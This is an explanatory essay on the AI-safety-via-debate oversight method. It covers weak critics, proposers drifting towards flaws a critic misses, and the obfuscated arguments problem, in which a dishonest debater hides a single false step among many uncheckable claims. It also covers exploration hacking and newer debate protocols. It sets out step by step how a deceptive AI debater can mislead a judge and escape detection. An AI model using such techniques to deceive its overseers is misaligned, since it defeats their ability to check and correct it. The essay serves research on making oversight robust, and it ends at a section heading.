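A more sceptical judge would not solve the problem. Suppose the judge stops declaring winners and pays the proposer according to the beliefs in the table. With a random critic, the proposer earns 0.5002 for every surviving claim, true or false, and loses that payment on a false claim once in 1,024 debates. The gap between the expected payments for true and false claims is now about half as large as before. The critic never brought out the information that separates true claims from false ones, and no payment rule can supply it.

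The comparison of a with b also assumes that the proposer can produce a correct answer whenever it tries. On a hard problem, an honest attempt might succeed only 40% of the time. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of honest mistakes, it accepts honest attempts 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42). A polished falsehood that is accepted half the time does better, even though the judge accepts correct answers much more often. For honesty to be the better strategy on this problem, the critic has to keep the acceptance rate for polished falsehoods below 42%.

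*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports both kinds of judging error for language models working on programming problems and logic puzzles. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same, so the acceptance gap widened. The paper considers accepting a wrong answer the worse error because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. This is true of a single answer, but over many answers, rejecting 10% more of the correct ones narrows the gap as much as accepting 10% more of the wrong ones. If a critic were strong enough to persuade the judge to reject every answer, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

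*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives an example of a critic that leaves the proposer stuck. In every round, the proposer answers the same yes-or-no question and gives one of two arguments, only one of which is sound. The judge rules for the truth if the proposer uses the sound argument, regardless of what the critic says, and otherwise follows the critic. The proposer doesn't know which argument is sound, so it starts with a random combination of answer and argument and switches only when it loses.

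If the critic always agrees with the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument wins, so it keeps giving the wrong answer in every later round. This happens one time in four. If the critic always disagrees, the proposer wins only with the correct answer and the sound argument. It then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the training lasts.

A critic is often scored by its losses against the strongest possible proposer. That proposer always gives the right answer with the sound argument and beats every critic in every round, so all critics tie and even the agreeable critic counts as optimal. The paper recommends scoring the critic on regret instead, meaning the losses it could have avoided. A critic incurs regret only for each refutable claim that it let through.

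### The critic's worst blind spot

In the tree model, all lies are equally easy to catch. Some real flaws are harder to catch than others, and a proposer in training drifts towards the ones its critic misses.

In a hypothetical example, one critic exposes every flaw except a particular misuse of a statistical test, while another exposes 60% of flaws of every kind. With either critic, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers, rejects any answer with an exposed flaw and accepts any answer whose flaw stays hidden. At first, 50% of the proposer's answers are correct, 49% have ordinary flaws and 1% misuse the test. Each round of training then scales each kind of answer's share in proportion to how often the judge accepted it.

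Before training, the critic with the blind spot looks far better. It exposes 98% of the wrong answers and gives a judge accuracy of 89%, compared with 70% for the other critic. This is what happens to proposer accuracy:

| Rounds of training | Critic with one blind spot | Critic that exposes 60% of every kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 67% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.9% |
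| 20 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 6% | over 99.9% |

With the first critic, one round eliminates the ordinary flaws, and training seems to succeed. But the judge accepts every answer that misuses the test and only 80% of correct answers, so the ratio of misuses to correct answers grows by a quarter each round, and misuses eventually dominate. The second critic misses far more at the start, but no kind of false answer is accepted more than 40% of the time against it, so correct answers always do better. If the proposer optimises for acceptance, training favours correct answers only when they are accepted more often than the most successful kind of false answer, and the average acceptance rate across all false answers is a poor guide to whether they are.

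Demski makes much the same argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Under his two-to-one scoring rule, honesty wins if convincing lies are more than twice as hard to find as true refutations. But lies vary in difficulty, so he concludes that the easiest lie would have to be twice as hard to find as the hardest true refutation. He also notes that a debater can lie freely if refuting lies is so hard that opponents mostly don't try.

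Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. The table supports them, since the second critic's random misses did no lasting harm. But random errors don't always average out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes a learning problem in which two cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes in total, on average, if every verdict is right. If an average of k verdicts are wrong, at random times, the debaters can be forced to make at least 1.5k mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use. For some harder problems, where a perfect judge would still allow d mistakes, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. These are worst-case results about specially constructed problems, and they don't predict how a language model would do.

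A fixed critic is the most exposed to this kind of exploitation because its blind spot doesn't change while the proposer learns. That would explain why fixed critics did no better than no critic in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues. A critic that is also being trained has a chance to learn which answers keep beating it.

### Approximately optimal play

Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave when they play almost optimally. They hope such debaters would still try to be honest, and would miss some arguments but not mislead the judge on purpose. They call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also note that whether nearly optimal play is honest is a separate question from whether training can find such play.

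Regret is one way to define "nearly optimal". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that, with a reliable judge, the proposer's wrong answers cannot outnumber the debates it lost plus the refutable claims that the critic let through. Every wrong answer is refutable, so either the critic refutes it and the proposer loses, or the critic fails and the miss counts as regret. For example, if the proposer gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong and the critic refutes 30 of those answers, the proposer has at least 30 losses and the critic at least 10 misses. If training brings both losses and misses close to zero, the number of wrong answers must also be close to zero.

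One of the two numbers can be very misleading on its own. In the tree model, a proposer that gave 1,000 false answers against a random critic would still win about 999 of the debates on average.

Developers can count the proposer's losses, but they can't count the critic's misses without knowing which surviving claims were refutable. Holding the proposer (Alice) fixed while continuing to train the critic (Bob) could help. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as a test for exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them. If Alice's reward falls sharply, she had been winning with answers that a better-trained Bob could defeat. If it barely changes, that is evidence that Bob had little left to find, although a flaw he can't learn about would produce the same result.

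Buhl and colleagues don't expect training to remove every error. They aim for an upper limit on the share of wrong answers, and would use the system only where a few errors cannot do much damage.

### Keeping the debaters matched

Even an honest critic that is as good as its training allows can be too weak. If Alice is much stronger than Bob and tells lies he cannot refute, she gets as much reward for lying as for telling the truth, and perhaps more if the lies are easier to defend.

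*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when the players differ in ability. It measures ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, compared with 13.5% in the party game Mafia and about 10% in games about hidden flaws in code and about war. All these rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. Debate seems to tolerate a mismatch better than the other games, but a success rate of about one-half is still a poor basis for trust.

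The original paper addresses such mismatches with self-play, in which the two players share weights and improve together from a weak start. In the tree model, a poor critic might be good enough against a poor liar, because a clumsy false claim contains many errors. If three of the four subclaims are false at every level, a random critic reaches a false piece 24% of the time. If two are false, the figure is 3%. It drops to 1 in 1,024 only after the proposer has learned to confine the falsehood to a single branch. If the critic learns to find errors as quickly as the proposer learns to hide them, the acceptance gap never closes.

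The critic may still fall behind the proposer, however. Even when they share weights, hiding a flaw and finding it aren't necessarily equally difficult. The starting point of training also matters. Barnes told Filan that training could begin from scratch, with a model that learns about the world only from verdicts on its claims, or with a pretrained language model. She considered starting from scratch inefficient, but it would give the model an aligned training signal from the beginning. Experimenters now use pretrained models, which have been trained on a great deal of persuasive writing before their first debate, so the proposer may skip the early stage when its arguments are clumsy enough for a weak critic to be useful.

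Debate between matched debaters also needs a judge who leans towards the truth. Barnes said she was first drawn to debate partly because she saw little hope for oversight in general if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched agents argue.

### Rewarding good moves before play is good

The judging rule has to reward improvement during the long period when neither debater plays well. Irving and colleagues expect behaviour near the optimum to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially how much weight the judge gives better arguments compared with exposed flaws.

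Telling the judge to pick the side that is more likely to be right can work badly. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of eight numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. A good debater would state the sum of each half and let the opponent dispute one. Early in training, however, those half-sums are as unreliable as the totals, and an opponent's failure to dispute one is no evidence that it is right. Splitting the sum therefore makes a debater no more credible and gives the opponent more to attack. Even when Bob catches Alice in an error, the judge has little reason to pick him, because there is no evidence that his own total is right.

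Late in training, the same instruction fails for a different reason. The judge has seen that Alice, who answers first, is nearly always right, so it sides with her by default. Bob's objections are mostly false by then, so the judge pays little attention to them. Alice could therefore start making mistakes without losing any reward.

A stricter rule makes the outcome depend entirely on the disputed part. Once Bob challenges a half-sum, the judge ignores the total and decides only who is right about that half. After two splits, the dispute is about a pair of numbers that the judge can add, so the reward depends on something the judge can check at every stage of training. The wrong answer will still win sometimes. If Alice's total is false and Bob challenges the half she got right, she wins, but the loss trains Bob to choose better.

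This rule leaves open who chooses what the debate focuses on. Barnes observed that when two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't know physics can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the debaters can. Her solution was to let a debater choose the focus by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater regains those points by reaching a real error, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding anything. Without the deduction, a dishonest debater could force a draw in every debate by steering it to a pointless question, and Barnes worried about such draws as much as about outright dishonest wins.

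The charge works best for a critic that can locate the error. Suppose a critic loses one point for each choice and gains ten for exposing a lie. In the five-level tree, a perfect critic that attacks a false claim gains five points overall. A critic that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each level gains 0.9 points on average. One that chooses correctly 80% of the time loses 1.7 points on average, so it would do better to stay silent, even if it has correctly identified the claim as false.

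## Why an able opponent may still fail to find the flaw

Even a skilled, well-trained critic that is as strong as the proposer can miss a flaw. When researchers at OpenAI tested debate on people in 2019 and 2020, they found that a debater can make a false argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find, including the debater who made it.

### Experts arguing before laypeople

In the tests that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, people stood in for AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the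 ice melts?

The researchers wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The first judges were online crowdworkers, who tended to rush. They then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

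One reason was that the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question to gain time. To prevent this, the team divided debates into rounds. Each debater made two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

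### Making a debater commit to one meaning

Short claims about unfamiliar subjects are often ambiguous, and the dishonest debater learned to exploit this. Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater says the tub will overflow when the air escapes, and gives two claims in support:

1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, water spills over.

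If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first claim is true because the ice sinks lower, and the second is false because it ignores the space the air used to take up under water. If it means the ice and the air together, the second claim is true and the first is false. The dishonest debater can wait to see which claim the opponent attacks, then choose the meaning that makes that claim true. The honest debater can try to explain the trick, but this takes up much of a tight character limit, and Barnes and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably.

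Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. The team instead used cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no information about what happened after the statement.

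In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which of its two claims is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second claim, and if it says "the ice and the air", the first. If it answers at random, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two contradictory answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

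Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers had to approximate this. A human debater who got an unexpected answer could go back to the round where the disputed phrase first appeared and replay the debate from there, or question a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

In theory, cross-examination also extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. But Barnes and colleagues worried about its effect on training. A dishonest debater benefits when its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict them. They suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium.

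### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Even after a debater has committed to one meaning, the opponent still has to find the mistake. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water, so the debaters were perfectly matched and knew each other's thoughts. She believed that without friction both pipes would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

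Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises under four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.
- A few wrong steps are enough to make the whole argument fail.
- The argument is so large that picking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a wrong one.
- When the honest debater makes a large argument of their own, they can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

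Irving and colleagues had recognised that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create this situation in ordinary language, with arguments that looked much like honest ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give an example from programming in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. A code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither the author nor the reviewer knows where they are.

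In Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration, the debaters disagree about whether the number RSA-2048 has any smaller factors. It is the product of two large primes, but nobody knows what they are.

The honest debater says that it does, because a standard test shows the number is not prime. To show that the test is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime.

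The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller factors. They pick a value X and claim that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. They choose X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell which range to attack could keep narrowing it until they found the factors, a problem nobody can solve. The dishonest debater can claim that the honest argument also contains a mistake that is hard to locate.

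Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say it is very unlikely to contain a mistake and the other say it probably contains one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. An honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that the proof has none. In their physics debates, they found no such difference in difficulty that an honest debater could point to.

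### How nearly certain steps lead to a false conclusion

A construction in formal logic illustrates this quantitatively. Suppose Alice wants to argue for a statement F that she and Bob both know is false. She picks a statement A that neither can check and that is equally likely to be true or false. For example, A might be that some enormous number has an even number of prime factors. Alice then claims that A is true and that A implies F.

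Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply F, which is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because logicians treat any implication from a false statement as true. Bob knows that one claim is wrong but has only a 50% chance of picking it.

Alice can then defend either claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks another uncheckable statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. However many times she splits the argument, exactly one of the final claims is false.

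| Splits | Final claims | Chance that a given final claim is true | Bob's chance of reaching the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

At the start, Alice says that F is certainly true and Bob says that it is certainly false. After ten splits, they are arguing about whether a claim is 100% or 99.9% likely, and the judge has to decide on that difference. Asking debaters to state their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggested for arguments built from weak evidence, would help very little, because Bob could accuse Alice only of being overconfident by a tenth of a percentage point.

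Cross-examination doesn't help either. Alice can give consistent answers to every question about what she means, and she doesn't know herself which of her claims is false.

In ordinary language, the method is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

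The prime-counting debate can fail in the same way. Barnes and colleagues consider two debaters who know the correct total for a large range but can only estimate the counts for its parts. Suppose Alice's total is too high by eight, she spreads the excess evenly, and it takes 20 splits to reach a range small enough to count. If Bob has to guess at every split, he reaches one of the eight errors about once in 131,000 debates.

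### Why a stronger critic doesn't solve the problem

Bob does no better here than the random critic of the previous section, even though he may be an excellent debater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, likewise says that a debater facing an obfuscated argument is reduced to guessing.

More computing power doesn't help Bob much, because extending the argument takes Alice far less work than searching it takes him. She states two claims at each split, so 20 splits require 40 claims from her, while Bob would have to examine about a million to be sure of finding the false one. If he became 1,000 times faster, she could cancel out the improvement with ten more splits. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the same imbalance, in which a dishonest strategy that takes little computation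 can force the honest debater to solve an intractable problem.

Self-play makes Alice stronger along with Bob, so it doesn't give him an advantage over her. Letting Bob read Alice's internal activations wouldn't show him where the flaw is if she can't find it herself.

A better critic helps if its extra knowledge shows it where to look. For example, a mathematician may quickly see that a lemma is suspicious, but no such intuition helps anyone find the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano expect problems when the argument is structured very differently from the critic's own understanding. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience, yet unable to break that experience down into steps a layperson could check.

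This weakens the theoretical case for debate, since the PSPACE theorem assumes unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use randomness. Debate could still help people judge arguments too long for them to read, as long as the AI systems could check the whole argument.

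Barnes and Christiano would also trust a larger argument if its conclusion could be false only when many of its steps were wrong. For instance, if a false conclusion required at least 10% of the steps to be wrong, checking 22 steps at random would catch a wrong one about 90% of the time.

### Why the judge can't reject every large argument

A judge who rejected every argument large enough to hide a mistake would also reject some honest arguments, which can be just as large and fragile. Barnes and Christiano mapped out an honest argument for one of their physics questions, and it already contained around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

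A judge may not be able to spot an obfuscated argument by checking whether it differs from the way the debater actually reached the answer, because honest debaters may also have to replace their intuitions with long explanations that a layperson can follow. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can't always tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

Spot checks don't reliably show whether an argument is sound either. If an argument has 1,024 final claims and is equally likely to contain one false claim or none, the judge would have to check 911 claims without finding a mistake to become 90% confident that the argument is sound.

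The judge's decision rule makes little difference to the debaters' incentives. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic fails to find a false claim, true arguments always win, but so do 99.9% of the obfuscated ones. If the judge rejects a large argument whenever the critic insists that it must contain a mistake, dishonest critics will say this about true arguments too, so both kinds will lose. Under either rule, true arguments are accepted at most 0.1 percentage points more often than obfuscated ones, so training barely rewards telling the truth. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

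The second rule does keep false arguments out, but Barnes has said that the difficulty is doing so while keeping the honest arguments that people can't check without debate.

### Replies to the problem

One reader of the 2020 report suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because it avoided a simpler approach based on energy, but that she didn't know quantum physics and would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like there.

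Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The researchers said that this would work and was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. But it works only when the full argument can be written out, and the original hope was that debate could handle arguments far too large to write out.

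Amplification has the same problem. A model can split a question into subquestions it can't answer, and the final result may look just like one from a good decomposition unless someone examines the entire tree.

Christiano proposed imitative generalisation, a method meant to put what a model has learned from data into a form that people can inspect. In Barnes's example, a model learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands in snow, and it might learn to look for snow instead of a wolf-like dog. Imitative generalisation would search for written instructions that help people label the photographs correctly and that those people find reasonable beforehand. People would reject the instruction "label anything in snow a husky". Debaters could then appeal to such instructions without defending each rule of thumb from scratch. Barnes told Filan that no version of this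 yet looked workable, because the instructions would have to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network while remaining understandable to people.

Later researchers have tried changing the rules of debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores letting the critic test the proposer on related problems whose answers the critic already knows. The test works only in some cases.

### How often does this happen?

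There is limited evidence that obfuscation is a common problem, even among human debaters. Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They wrote several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practiced debater could probably produce them in general. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had many easier ways to cause confusion.

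In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said the method for building these arguments might not work for every claim. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

There is even less evidence from debates between AI models. Irving commented in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The main failure Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 was a critic that misled the judge. They used competition mathematics, where solutions are usually short enough for a capable critic to check every step, so obfuscation had little chance to appear. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models under rules designed to prevent obfuscation, but the models settled into uninformative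 strategies, so the results are a poor test of the problem.

Barnes would like more experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She thinks a method should lead these judges to the right answer very reliably, and that a statistically significant improvement over a baseline is too low a standard.

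## Protocols designed to let a limited honest debater win

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to name a false step that he can't find. Theorists have responded by changing what each debater must do. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), Alice has to write out every step, so Bob can check them all. In prover-estimator debate (2025), Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true. In a protocol published in October 2026, Bob picks steps at random, and Alice loses if her argument is too fragile for random checks to work.

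All three protocols treat human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the judge can query, but they can't inspect how people reach their answers. The debaters predict what a person would say, which takes no human time, so only the judge's questions go to real people.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater and the judge both need only limited effort. As in the circuit example, Alice writes down every step of her task, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

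The honest side can win with about as much work as the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The extra power doesn't help Alice defend a false answer, because the answer needs at least one wrong step and Bob can find it by repeating the work. Nor does it help Bob attack a correct transcript, which has no wrong step for him to name. Alice also can't rely on a claim that nobody can check, such as that some enormous number has an even number of prime factors, because she would have to write out a checkable argument for it.

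The judge's work stays small no matter how long the transcript is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model drafting a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Human raters would read a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract was ten pages long or a thousand.

The debaters' work does grow with the length of the transcript, which narrows the range of questions the protocol can handle. It covers answers that a person with enough time could check by reading a complete written argument, while the PSPACE theorem also covered answers whose arguments are far too long for anyone to write down. In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for software, this restriction would require a programmer to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any objection a reviewer could raise.

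Human raters don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which Alice predicts how they will split. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw and says that 75% of raters would agree that the study has this flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at only that study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

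If Bob doesn't object, the debaters settle the step by chance, with a 75% probability of leaving the study out. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the study stays out. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked randomly. This stops a dishonest debater from picking chance events to suit its story, a problem Irving and colleagues had raised.

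Small errors in these probabilities can still add up over a long task. The guarantee therefore requires that if no single judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate.

The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K², but not with the length of the task. But even with K = 1, the judge has to notice when Alice's figure is off by 1/600 and, with the published protocol's constants, needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would need much looser tolerances.

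Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, which may be too difficult for them. They leave open what happens when raters are wrong about some questions rather than just divided on them.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short debates of the original proposal, in which nobody writes out the whole argument. Alice is the prover, a kind of proposer, and Bob is the estimator, a critic who gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

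1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and for each combination of them.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can check.

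In this zero-sum game, Alice scores when she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and her score is the size of his error. At the last level, the error is the gap between his probability and the judge's verdict. At earlier levels, it is the gap between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. Alice also gets a small opening reward if her answer matches Bob's first estimate.

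Suppose Alice makes a claim that both debaters know is false, and splits it into four subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to attack one and would pick correctly 25% of the time. Under this protocol, he instead says that exactly one is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. This is consistent with his earlier estimate that the whole claim has no chance of being true, so Alice can't point to an inconsistency.

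She picks a subclaim anyway and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25. One time in four it is false and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. A truthful answer would have earned the opening reward, so she does worse by lying.

Splitting again doesn't help Alice. Bob gives each of the four new pieces a 93.75% chance of being true. Alice now gains 0.0625 15 times out of 16 and loses 0.9375 once, so her average gain is again zero. Under the original rules, every extra split made it harder for Bob to win. In the argument about RSA-2048, Bob now only has to say how likely each range is to contain a factor, rather than find one. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't show that he is wrong.

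The protocol lets Bob win without finding the flaw, but only if he knows as much as Alice. If she knew which of the four subclaims was false and he didn't, she could pick a true one every time and gain 0.25. Irving confirmed this in the comments on his and Brown-Cohen's post about the protocol. He thinks Alice can't hide much from Bob if they are similar models and Bob can see her thoughts or her context.

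### Why the argument must survive small errors

Bob could also misuse his freedom to doubt everything. The protocol handles this by raising the stakes at each level and requiring Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts cannot greatly change its conclusion.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 12 studies are sound and support it, and eight of them do. Alice truthfully says that it is effective. Bob says there is no chance of that. With one split, the opening reward is worth 1/16 of a point, the consistency check up to 1/4, and the judge's final check up to 1. Bob can continue in two ways:

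- He tells the truth about the studies. His estimates now imply that the drug works, which contradicts his first answer, and Alice gains 1/4 at the consistency check.
- He keeps his story consistent by claiming that two of the eight studies are wrong. If he spreads the doubt evenly, each has a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. The judge confirms that the study is sound, and she gains 1/4.

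Any mixture of the two also costs him 1/4. If he had agreed with Alice at the start, he would have lost only 1/16.

The stability number ρ (rho) limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most some amount, the conclusion's probability can be off by at most ρ times that amount. In the drug example, Bob had to lower the studies' probabilities by 25 percentage points to move the conclusion by 100, so ρ is 4. The stakes rise by the same factor at each level, from 1/16 to 1/4 to 1.

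This arrangement fails when an argument is fragile. Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 papers and only 50 support it. Bob can overturn it by saying that one of the 50 is wrong, which he does by giving each a 98% chance of being right. Alice then gains only 0.02 at the final check, less than the 1/16 Bob would have lost by being honest. Bob therefore does better by lying, and Alice gets little reward for her true answer.

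Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. A lack of stability makes the protocol less useful, but in their analysis it doesn't reward lying, because Bob can still assign low probabilities to a bad argument. In their software example, an honest Alice supplies enough tests that her code still looks sound even if Bob doubts any one of them.

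The first version of the paper defined stability by how likely each subclaim was given the others, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The protocol guarantees that if Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument, honesty earns her at least a fixed minimum, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for any strategy Alice might use, a Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So she earns the most by answering all of them correctly.

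However, with five levels and ρ = 4, the minimum is only 1/4,096 of a point, while the final check is worth up to a whole point. Almost any bias in the judge could outweigh this minimum, as with the random critic's tiny reward for honesty.

Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false. Twelve studies give 4,096 combinations. The theorem's bound on his computation grows with the cube of the number of combinations, and the cube of 4,096 is about 69 billion, so the protocol suits arguments that have only a few parts at each level.

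The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him. Its procedure starts Bob with evenly spread probabilities and corrects them until Alice has no way to tell them from the truth. Each correction needs the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure can't be carried out.

### One strategy for every opponent, or one for each

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can use the same strategy against any Alice, checking every step and naming one that is wrong. This is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs a best response, which is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent and may do badly against another.

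For example, suppose the flaw in Alice's false arguments is in the third of the four subclaims 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. If Bob still gives every subclaim a 75% chance of being true, Alice can say that his estimate for the first is too low and gain 0.15 on average. If Bob has learned this pattern, he says 90%, 90%, 30% and 90%, and her advantage disappears.

Now suppose Alice changes her habits so that the flaw is usually in the first subclaim. Bob still gives that subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but it is true only 30% of the time. Alice picks it, says his probability is too high, and gains 0.60 on average. Bob now does worse than if he had never adapted to her old habits.

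An honest Alice doesn't have this problem, because the same truthful strategy protects her against every Bob, so only Bob has to keep adjusting. The guarantee therefore applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has had time to adapt to her.

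The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If training goes as the theorem requires and the permitted error rate is 5%, Alice may be wrong on up to 5% of questions. If only 1% of the questions concern drug safety, she could be wrong on every drug safety question.

### Random checks on arguments that can absorb mistakes

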